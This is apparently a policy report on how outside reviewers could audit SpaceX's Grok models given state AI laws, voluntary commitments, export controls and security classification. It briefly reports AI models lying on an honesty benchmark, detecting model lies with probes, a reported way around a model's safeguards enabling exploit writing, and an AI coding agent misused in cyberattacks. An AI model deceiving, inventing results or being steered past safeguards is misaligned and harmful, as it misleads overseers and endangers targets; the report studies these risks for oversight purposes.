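Congress may replace much of this. The White House has proposed a federal law that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal as not yet enacted in July. An executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal them. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, appeared in the same week in June as OpenAI's proposal for a federal system.

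The FRONTIER Act is another federal proposal. Some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues, but a bill gives a reviewer no rights until it passes, and its terms may change before then. If Congress overrides the state laws before it creates federal duties, SpaceX will lose its main binding US obligations to publish and report AI risks, and only voluntary commitments will remain.

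### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a full audit. Auditors would check a company's claims and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, theft of models or data, and broader social harms such as addiction to AI.

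Proponents of full audits argue that auditors should examine the whole company, since a model that looks safe in isolation may be dangerous because of who can use it or what it connects to. Models that the company never releases can also cause harm. Auditors would therefore examine how models work internally, how they are trained, how the company allocates computing power, and its records of safety decisions. They would also interview staff.

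Because audits differ in how much they can establish, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What a reader can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor has examined particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provided | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | The auditor has seen more confidential information, relied less on the company's statements and looked at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
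| AAL-3 | The auditor has taken still less on trust across systems and processes | No |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception by the company that would change the result | No |

An audit report that doesn't state its assurance level can easily mislead. For example, readers would learn little about how SpaceX uses Grok internally from a favorable AAL-1 report on the public version. A change to the model or the software around it can also make a finding wrong within days, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after major changes. The methods are still immature, and Krywko (2026) noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the ways of evaluating them.

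The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach fell well short of a full audit. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

### How much access an auditor needs

Companies and auditors mostly argue about access to the model. Goyal and colleagues tested how far two other resources, data and computing power, can make up for a lack of access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied what each probe had access to, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

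In the first experiment, probes estimated whether 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups differently. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access did. Another set of probes had to detect when a developer presented a model's response to one input as its response to another. Success at this task depended on deeper access, especially to the layers of the network nearest the input.

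They also tested whether probes could detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the models' internals helped, but access to one hidden layer provided most of the benefit. On kinds of lies that were not in the training data, more access did not always help, but larger probes still did better.

The two sides could use these results to negotiate. SpaceX could give an auditor plenty of computing power from its data centers without revealing any secrets. But an auditor working on SpaceX's machines would need some assurance that the company was not watching the tests and adjusting its answers.

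These experiments do not show that access matters little, however. The classifiers were tiny, and the language models were well below the current frontier. The researchers also had labeled examples of lies, which an auditor of a new model may not have. Access mattered most in the experiments that involved dishonesty, by a developer or by a model, so a reviewer who cannot assume that the company is honest should make access the last thing to give up.

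Even an AAL-2 audit could miss part of an integrated developer's risk. Brundage and colleagues include digital systems, computing hardware and governance in their audits, but they wrote for AI companies in general and did not focus on satellites or launch sites. An auditor of SpaceX would also need a list of every physical system Grok can send commands to, Grok's permissions, logs of its commands, and a test of whether staff can override Grok. If Grok has no such connections, the auditor would need enough access to confirm that.

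### SpaceX's safety framework and outside ratings

SpaceX inherited its approach to AI safety from xAI, which published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025. The framework covers loss of control over AI and malicious use, such as help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It usefully sets numerical limits. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that it should refuse.

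The main limit for loss of control required a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In xAI's own 2025 tests, its Grok 4 models lied between 40% and 50% of the time. A limit just above the current score does little to constrain a developer, and a test of honesty in conversation is weak evidence of how an AI agent would behave with access to a satellite network. The 2025 framework set no limits for Grok controlling spacecraft or serving armed forces.

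Outside groups have rated xAI's safety practices poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D in both 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, in which no company scored above a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored xAI's risk management at 18% in 2025, compared with 35% for Anthropic, the highest score. Both groups mostly judged policies and disclosures, so a company that writes better documents can score higher without having a safer model. All of these ratings predate xAI's merger with SpaceX. The ratings are good reasons to ask for an audit but cannot replace one.

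### What outside reviewers can see at SpaceX

The table compares the main things an audit needs with what current laws and promises provide for four parts of SpaceX. A cell is empty if none of the texts described above gives an outside reviewer that item. For satellites, the table also counts filings with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

| What an audit needs | Public Grok | Government Grok | Grok used inside SpaceX | Satellite control systems |
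|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of safeguards | Promised (Accord, CAISI) | Possible (CAISI) | Unclear (Accord) | Empty |
| Access to the model's internals | On demand (EU) | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Company documents | On demand (EU); published framework (California) | Empty | Risk summaries (California) | License filings (FCC) |
| Staff interviews and full logs | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
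| Reports of serious incidents | Required (California, EU) | Partly required (California) | Required (California) | Some failures and maneuvers (FCC) |
| Freedom to publish findings | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Thirteen of the 24 cells are empty, including every cell in the rows for interviews and publication. The public version of Grok has the most outside review, while the government version and the satellites, which could do more damage in a war, have much less.

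Some of these gaps may be smaller in practice. SpaceX's contract with its Accord auditor could provide for interviews, logs and a public report, and the Pentagon can test what it buys. But the Pentagon wants the product to be useful as well as safe, so its tests can't fully replace independent ones.

SpaceX reports to the FCC how often its satellites maneuver to avoid collisions. These reports help show whether the network is operating safely, but they don't show whether an AI model chose the maneuvers or what else that model could have done.

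Tesla's robots are not in the table because SpaceX does not own them. Tesla has not signed the Accord, so an auditor hired under the Accord would have no right to examine a Grok model running in an Optimus robot unless the contract between SpaceX and Tesla allowed it.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor and can control publication through the contract. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the board, which should protect it from managers who dislike its findings. That protection is weak at SpaceX because even independent committee members depend on Musk's votes for their seats.

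Companies commonly pay their own auditors. An auditor that expects to lose a large client after a bad report has a reason to soften the report, even if the contract forbids interference. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic had volunteered to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that the company acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

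The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, is meant to limit this pressure. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep editorial control and have no other significant business with the company. They would also have funding that continued after an unflattering report, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and as much access as the company's own senior risk staff. The company could redact their work only temporarily and for specific reasons, such as protecting security or customers' data. The letter cites a post by Musk as one of the calls by company leaders for embedded evaluators, so a reviewer can reasonably ask whether SpaceX accepts these conditions as well as the general idea.

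The condition on other business is harder for an integrated developer to meet. A large consulting firm might audit Grok while also advising SpaceX on defense contracts or selling it software for its factories. A small nonprofit is less likely to have those ties, but it may have no one who understands satellite control.

Nonprofit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traced ties between members of the AI Evaluator Forum and the AI industry through donors and staff who had moved between the two. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argued that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

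Ties like these do not prove that anyone has changed a finding, and nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked in or near the industry. But some of the people who propose stronger audits also lead organizations that could carry them out. Brundage and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The Accord's dates leave little time to settle such rules before the companies hire reviewers.

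### The case for confidentiality

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use even ordinary query access to reverse engineer a model, extract its training data, copy its abilities into another model or find ways around its safeguards. Deeper access, such as letting an auditor keep a copy of the model on its own computers, adds to the danger. Thieves then have a second place to steal the model from, and a small evaluator may have much weaker security than the developer. A detailed public report could also show attackers which safeguards fail. An auditor's visit to SpaceX might also expose customers' private messages or military information.

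These arguments are strong against sending copies of a model to many outsiders, but much weaker against letting a few inspect it on site. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hackers they hire to test their security. Anthropic even runs its models on computers it rents from SpaceX, a direct competitor. AI companies can evidently protect sensitive information by contract when they have a commercial reason to.

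Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, in the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public could receive a redacted report, while the board and, in some cases, a regulator received the full one. The company should not have the final say on redactions, because the people responsible for a problem can have trouble telling an embarrassing finding from a dangerous one.

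SpaceX can waive its own trade secrets if it wants to, but it cannot waive export controls or the classification of government information.

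## Checking what export controls allow reviewers to see

Under export controls, a reviewer's access to a document can depend on the reviewer's immigration status as well as the document's contents. SpaceX can show a rocket drawing to an American auditor in Texas without an export license, but it needs the government's permission to show it to her British colleague in the same room.

The State Department administers ITAR, the rules for defense articles, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. ITAR is generally stricter, so a reviewer first needs to know which rules cover the item.

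### Rockets, satellites and military AI

The State Department's US Munitions List identifies the items covered by ITAR. The version on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, puts space launch vehicles in the same entry as missiles. The list also includes rocket engines, guidance systems, launch sites and robots specially designed to handle rockets, so nearly all of SpaceX's launch hardware falls under ITAR.

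ITAR also covers defense services, which include helping a foreign person analyze a failed launch, even if nobody shares technical data. If an AI system planned a launch that failed, SpaceX would need approval or an exemption before it helped a British investigator work out why.

ITAR covers satellites that gather signals intelligence, attack other spacecraft or contain classified equipment, while most ordinary communications satellites fall under the EAR. But ITAR also covers satellites that "autonomously perform collision avoidance". On a plain reading, that could include Starlink satellites, although SpaceX may have a government ruling that puts them under the EAR. A reviewer should ask for the classification in writing.

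Adding AI can move a satellite from the EAR to ITAR. A satellite with a modest camera may fall under the EAR, but it would come under ITAR if its onboard software could detect and track moving vehicles by itself in real time. The satellites whose AI most needs checking may therefore be the ones that the fewest people are allowed to inspect.

The Munitions List has no entry for general-purpose AI models, but ITAR covers software "directly related to" a defense article. A version of Grok adapted to guide a missile would therefore fall under ITAR, while one that drafts Pentagon memos would not. A model that helps officers choose targets from satellite images is harder to classify, and its status may depend on what the developer changed for the military customer.

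### What counts as technical data

Reviewers mostly want information rather than hardware, and ITAR controls some of that information as technical data. eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term to include information required to design, make, operate, test or repair a defense article, whether in drawings, photographs or instructions. The definition excludes general engineering principles taught in universities, information in the public domain, and general descriptions of a system. A State Department rule published in the Federal Register (2014) also excluded some telemetry, the readings that a spacecraft sends to the ground.

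Export controls let a rocket company share a good deal with anyone. A safety policy is not the kind of technical data that export controls restrict just because a rocket company wrote it, and neither is a statement that Grok can propose satellite maneuvers but cannot order them. However, a log in which an engineer asks Grok to fix a fuel pump is probably technical data.

ITAR's definition of technical data includes information needed to operate a controlled item. A reviewer who wants to know whether staff can override an AI system will ask for the operating procedures. If the system controls a satellite covered by ITAR, those procedures may be technical data, even if the reviewer has no interest in how the satellite is built.

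### US persons and deemed exports

Under both sets of rules, a US person can be a citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder), a refugee, or someone with asylum. A company incorporated in the United States is also a US person, but that does not change the status of its employees. A German auditor with a green card can read ITAR data, while her German colleague on a work visa needs authorization, even if both work for the same American firm.

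The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Under the ITAR rule reproduced in LegalFix's *Release*, a conversation can count as a release, and so can a look at equipment if it reveals technical data.

The EAR are narrower. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, their deemed exports include only technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read), not object code (the form that computers run). The University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* explains that a foreign reviewer in the United States can usually operate a machine covered by the EAR without a license, but may need one to study how it works.

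The EAR and ITAR also treat citizenship differently. Under the EAR, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency matters. Under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residency, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes. A Canadian who gave up Chinese citizenship 20 years ago counts as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. This difference matters because the United States normally refuses ITAR licenses for China.

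### Licenses, exemptions and control plans

A company that wants to show unclassified technical data to a foreign reviewer usually applies to the State Department for a DSP-5 license. Classified data requires a DSP-85 license. For a site visit, the company must send details of the proposed discussions in advance, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*. This makes unexpected answers difficult to follow up, since the license may not cover the next question.

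Some exemptions could help reviewers. The most promising one for SpaceX applies when the Defense Department officially asks the company in writing to disclose the data. SpaceX then needs no State Department license, except to share the data with people from countries such as China. The Defense Department is one of SpaceX's main customers, so it could remove much of the obstacle to a foreign reviewer by making such a request.

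Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom also get easier terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) removed license requirements for certain spacecraft items and technology going to those three countries. ITAR has a separate exemption for trade among the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia under their AUKUS defense partnership. According to *U.S. space export controls* (Mannino and Perry, 2026), it applies only to "authorized users" and does not cover technologies on an excluded list. A British citizen who works for a small American nonprofit probably would not qualify.

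These arrangements change with diplomacy. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes a Commerce Department rule that may ease exports of certain commercial satellite technology to the United Arab Emirates but does not affect ITAR.

Companies that employ foreign staff often have a technology control plan, a document that sets out how they keep controlled material from people who aren't allowed to see it. The measures can include separate rooms, restricted folders, marked badges and escorts for visitors. A reviewer should ask to see the plan early. If SpaceX already lets foreign employees work on Grok while keeping rocket files from them, it can probably use the same measures for a foreign auditor.

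Storing or sending unclassified technical data does not count as an export if the data is properly encrypted, even if a foreign person could reach the encrypted file. But a company needs authorization to give that person the means to read it.

### Model weights, answers and spacecraft data

The law is clearest for rockets and least clear for AI models.

| Material | Likely position | What is unsettled |
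|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | "Technology" under the EAR, with no license requirement written specifically for them | Whether weights trained on rocket designs also contain ITAR technical data |
| Answers from a model | Using a model remotely is not an export | Whether Commerce can require a license for remote use anyway |
| Rocket designs | ITAR technical data | Little |
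| Satellite designs and control software | ITAR or the EAR, depending on what the satellite does | How to classify satellites that act autonomously |

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. But the weights of an unpublished model probably still count as technology under export rules, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, because anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture has the whole working model.

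If SpaceX trained Grok on its own rocket files, Grok might be able to reproduce parts of them. If it gave a foreign user working instructions for a rocket engine, that would release technical data, even though asking a chatbot a question is not normally an export. It is much less clear whether the weights would also become technical data, because nobody can find a rocket drawing by inspecting them. SpaceX could avoid this problem by keeping rocket data out of the models that outsiders test, and a reviewer should ask whether it does.

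### The June 2026 directive

The government tested how far these rules extend when it applied them to another developer, Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an is-informed letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license for specified exports. The letter covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and Mythos 5, a version with weaker safeguards. It told Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States" (quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*), so even Anthropic's own foreign employees could no longer use the models.

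The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers and outside researchers.

The government did not publish its reasons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which could reportedly let people use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic described the weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

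Commerce had often sent is-informed letters, mostly to stop chip companies from selling to particular buyers in China. It had never used one to bar every foreign person from an AI model.

On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was back in public use worldwide the next day. The episode lasted less than three weeks.

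The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a rule in the Export Administration Regulations about exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons.

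The main objection is that using a model remotely is not an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Companies widely interpreted opinions that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In 2016, BIS added that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release.

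Commerce could reply that people can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But people can also, with effort, work out source code from object code, and the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The risk of copying is a good argument for a new rule, but it does not show that Commerce already had the power.

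Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write into law powers that an agency already claims.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted it a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, Commerce could try the same legal theory again. A letter about Grok could immediately bar foreign reviewers from SpaceX's models, and they would have to stop work while lawyers argued about whether the letter was valid.

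### The dispute over British testing

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, lost access to some American models in September 2026. This time, the reports describe a White House request rather than an export order.

Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to some US organizations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the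 government wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. But Stan reported that neither company would comment, and the White House did not answer questions from Politico or Bloomberg. Nobody has published the request. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request or because of earlier talks with the government about who could have the model.

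On October 11, soon after the hold began, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but had no immediate response from Trump's representatives or either company. The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

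| | June directive | September request |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Letter from the Commerce Secretary | Request, known only through press reports |
| Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Who lost access | All foreign persons; in practice, everyone | UK AISI |
| Legal basis | Export law, though disputed | None reported |
| Could the company refuse? | Only by risking penalties or winning in court | Apparently yes, at some political risk |
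| How it ended | Commerce lifted it in writing | The British government said that access would continue |

If a company says that "export rules" prevent access, a reviewer should ask whether it has received a license requirement or is following a request. If it has received a license requirement, it can usually name the rule or the letter, even if it cannot show the text. If it is following a request, it has chosen to comply, and the reviewer can ask its board to defend that choice.

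Informal requests are harder to challenge because there is no order for a court to overturn. But Anthropic would have found it hard to treat any request in June as purely voluntary, since the Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply-chain risk. None of these reports says whether the White House asked SpaceX to withhold Grok from British testers.

### The security case for the rules

The case for export controls is strongest for rockets. The first rocket entry on the Munitions List covers any rocket, launch vehicle or missile that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, whether the load is a satellite or a warhead. Guidance systems and engines are hard to develop from scratch, and a single stolen design could save a government years of testing. Even a well-meaning reviewer could have a laptop containing such a design stolen.

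There is also evidence that AI models can be dangerous. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organizations, and the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also cites British government tests in which the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. A government that sees a new, much more capable model has good reason to fix its own systems before the model is widely available.

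That supports short delays and careful handling of weights, but not excluding foreign safety testers for long. UK AISI looks for the same kind of weakness that reportedly alarmed officials in June. Keeping its testers out leaves fewer people looking for ways around the safeguards, while attackers keep trying. Export controls also do little about models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that one of these, China's Kimi K3, could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a corporate network.

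### An example with eight reviewers

Suppose that a company makes rockets, satellites and a frontier model, and agrees to an audit in Texas by a team of eight. Five are American citizens. The other three are foreign nationals:

- a French lawyer with a green card;
- a British engineer in the United States on a work visa;
- a Canadian statistician, also on a work visa, who was once a Chinese citizen.

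The lawyer, one of the three foreign nationals, is a US person under the rules, so only the other two are foreign persons. The team asks for five kinds of material, none of it classified.

| Material | Six US persons | British engineer | Canadian statistician | What a license would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety policies and board minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless they contain technical data |
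| Answers from the public model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless Commerce sends a letter like the one in June |
| Model weights, with no rocket data in training | Yes | Probably | Probably | Nothing at present |
| Logs of rocket engineers using the model | Yes | No | No | Could admit the engineer; probably not the statistician |
| Source code for the satellites' collision-avoidance software | Yes | Probably, if under the EAR; no, if under ITAR | Same as the engineer | Matters only under ITAR, with the same result as for the logs |

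Pairing eight people with five kinds of material gives 40 combinations. Export law clearly blocks two of these without a license, or four if the satellite software falls under ITAR. The company may have other reasons to withhold material, especially the weights, but it cannot cite export law as the reason in most cases.

The blocked logs may be the only evidence of what the model did when engineers gave it real work, and the statistician may be the person best able to spot a pattern in them. The six US persons can read the logs, but if they describe an engine design to the other two, they make a deemed export. They can share conclusions about the model's behavior, such as how often it invented test results, as long as they leave out the technical details.

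The company could also prepare a second version of the logs with the rocket details removed. This would let all eight reviewers work together, but the company could also remove embarrassing passages. The reviewers who are US persons should therefore compare the two versions, which they can do without a license.

A license could let the British engineer read named sets of logs. An application can take weeks or longer, so the team should apply before the audit starts and describe the likely questions broadly. The statistician has a harder problem because ITAR counts his former Chinese citizenship, so the edited version may be his only realistic option.

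If the British engineer works from London, sending her controlled material is an ordinary export rather than a deemed one, and the team must secure its files and video calls as well as the meeting room. The American reviewers can use technical data abroad under an exemption for US persons, but only if they protect it from everyone else.

### When export law becomes an excuse

Companies have a strong incentive to withhold too much from reviewers. A willful ITAR violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, while a company usually faces no penalty for turning away a reviewer it invited voluntarily. Even an honest compliance officer will tend to refuse access when in doubt, and an executive who wants to hide something can cite that officer's advice.

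The Justice Department has accused SpaceX of misreading these rules before. In August 2023, it sued the company, alleging that between 2018 and 2022 SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refused to consider them. According to the department, SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law let it hire only citizens and green card holders. Musk had written publicly in 2020 that US law required at least a green card to work at SpaceX. Refugees and people with asylum count as US persons, so export law did not require SpaceX to treat them differently.

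SpaceX denied discriminating and challenged the department's use of in-house judges. A federal judge in Texas halted the case in November 2023, and the department moved to drop it in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. Because no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, the dispute is weak evidence about the company's motives. It is still good evidence that even a company with long experience of ITAR can describe it as stricter than it is. Audit firms could face similar claims if they staffed a SpaceX audit only with American citizens.

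A reviewer can test a refusal without being an export lawyer. The company should be able to name the entry on the Munitions List or the EAR's control list that covers the material, and say who decided it applied. It should also be able to say which pages contain the controlled information, so that it can release the rest. If the company says it cannot get a license, the reviewer can ask whether it has applied, and whether it has obtained licenses to show similar material to foreign customers or suppliers.

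Some refusals will still be reasonable after reviewers ask these questions. A foreign reviewer may have no lawful way to read an engine log, and a company may be honestly unsure how the rules apply to a new kind of satellite. The company can ask the State Department for a formal ruling on which rules apply, but the answer may come too late for the audit.

Reviewers can best test a company's export-control objection by offering a team of only US persons who will do all the work in the United States. The eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* states that, under ITAR, giving technical data to a US person in the United States is not an export. If the company still refuses to show that team unclassified records, it needs a reason other than export control.

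## Checking what security classification hides

A team made up entirely of US persons can lawfully read a rocket company's export-controlled drawings, but not its classified records. The French lawyer in the example above counts as a US person, but she is not a citizen, and only citizens can get a US security clearance, with rare and limited exceptions. Her American colleagues could get one, but they could then read only the records the government agreed they needed.

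### Clearances, need-to-know and special access programs

The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. Companies cannot classify anything on their own authority. The government tells them what to protect under each contract, usually through a form called a DD 254 and a classification guide. If a company says a record is classified, a reviewer can ask which contract's instructions make it so.

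The National Industrial Security Program sets the rules for contractors that handle classified information. Under its definitions in the eCFR, a person must have a favorable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know to access classified information. Need-to-know means someone responsible for the information has decided that the person requires it for authorized government work. An auditor with a top-secret clearance for work on missile-warning satellites could not use it to read a spy satellite's logs.

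A special access program has restrictions beyond the usual ones for its classification level, such as a list of the people who may know about it. The Pentagon acknowledges some of these programs and keeps the existence of others secret. It must report on them every year to Congress's defense committees, but for "waived" programs it can limit the details to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. An auditor who asks for a list of a company's AI projects may therefore get an incomplete one, and employees who know this may not be allowed to say so.

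Much of this secrecy is justified. Starshield's military uses include target tracking, reconnaissance and missile warning, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). An enemy who knew what the satellites could detect, and when, could hide from them. The executive order that governs classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily tell when officials break that rule. They can request a declassification review, but it may take years.

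### How an audit firm gets cleared

To see classified information, an audit firm needs a facility clearance as well as cleared employees. According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the firm cannot apply for that clearance itself and must be sponsored by a government agency or an already cleared contractor. It must also need the information for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement.

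SpaceX could probably sponsor its own auditor. Showing a government requirement would be harder, because the Accord is voluntary and an audit done to keep a voluntary promise may not count as one. The Pentagon could solve this by requiring the audit in a contract. A company that says its auditor lacks a clearance should therefore be able to say whether it has offered to sponsor the firm and whether it has asked the Pentagon to require the audit.

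The firm must also be organized and located in the United States and be free of excessive foreign control. It needs a cleared senior manager, a security officer and an official responsible for insider threats, although one employee can fill the last two roles. Permission to store classified documents is a separate decision. Large consulting firms with defense customers often meet these conditions already, while a small nonprofit that tests AI models may have to start from scratch. The Accord's December deadline for hiring auditors therefore favors the large firms, even though they are more likely to have conflicts of interest.

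The rules allow a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, which could suit an AI evaluator. The sponsoring agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. The clearance covers only that agency's information, so an auditor working on Starshield might need one from the Space Force and another from an intelligence agency. When a clearance ends, the auditor must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. If SpaceX later disputed a finding, the auditor might no longer have the documents to defend it.

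### SpaceX's classified work

SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that some of its government contracts require facility clearances and cleared employees. It described getting clearances as "a lengthy and uncertain process" and warned that it could lose contracts if it could not hire or keep enough cleared people. SpaceX had over 22,000 employees at the time. If a company of that size worries about finding cleared staff, a small audit firm will probably struggle to find them.

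SpaceX also maintains measures, agreed with the Department of War, to limit foreign influence over its classified work. Such measures can range from a board resolution to a proxy board of outsiders with security clearances.

The prospectus describes Starshield's work as observing the Earth, providing secure communications and carrying other organizations' instruments. When a satellite carries another organization's instruments, a reviewer could know that it exists, who built it and when it was launched without knowing what it does, which many of SpaceX's own engineers may not know either.

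SpaceX also warns that using AI could lead to the unauthorized disclosure of classified information. This suggests an unclassified question for a reviewer to ask, which is whether employees on classified programs can use Grok and, if so, which version. The warning is not evidence of a leak, since companies list many risks that never materialize.

A reviewer should also ask which legal entity holds each clearance. The government assesses parent companies and subsidiaries separately, so a clearance for SpaceX's satellite work would not automatically cover the subsidiary that trains Grok.

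Classification can also prevent a company's leaders from seeing some of its work. The industrial security rules in the eCFR require a cleared company's senior management official to "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations", but the company can formally exclude some other executives and directors. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that Musk had a top-secret clearance but lacked access to some of SpaceX's most sensitive programs. Unless his access has changed since then, he can choose the whole board of a company whose work he is not fully allowed to see. Members of the board committee that the Accord requires might also not be cleared to read an auditor's classified findings.

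### What changes on a classified network

The version of Grok on GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified work. In February 2026, xAI reportedly also agreed to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems.

Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so someone has to install a copy of the model on approved computers inside them. SpaceX might then update the public version several times while updates to the classified copy await security approval. The military might also have the copy trained further on secret documents. An auditor who reviewed the public version in the spring could have no way to find out whether the Pentagon was using the same model in the fall.

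The safeguards can differ as well. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. This is reasonable, since an intelligence analyst who studies chemical weapons needs a model that will discuss them. But an auditor who measures how often the public version refuses dangerous requests learns little about the government version. Filters that run on the developer's own servers may also be missing from a classified network unless someone installs them there.

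A company can monitor its public model for signs that a user is planning an attack or that the model is behaving strangely. Logs of classified conversations are usually classified, so the company's safety staff may see none of them unless they have the right clearance and the customer gives them access. As a result, the developer may know less about its model's most dangerous uses than about its everyday ones.

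Incident reports can fail to reach the state in the same way. If a model invents the location of a target and an officer notices, the officer's report may go up the military chain of command without reaching the company. SpaceX could not then tell California about the incident. Even if SpaceX did know, it could not include classified details in its report to the state.

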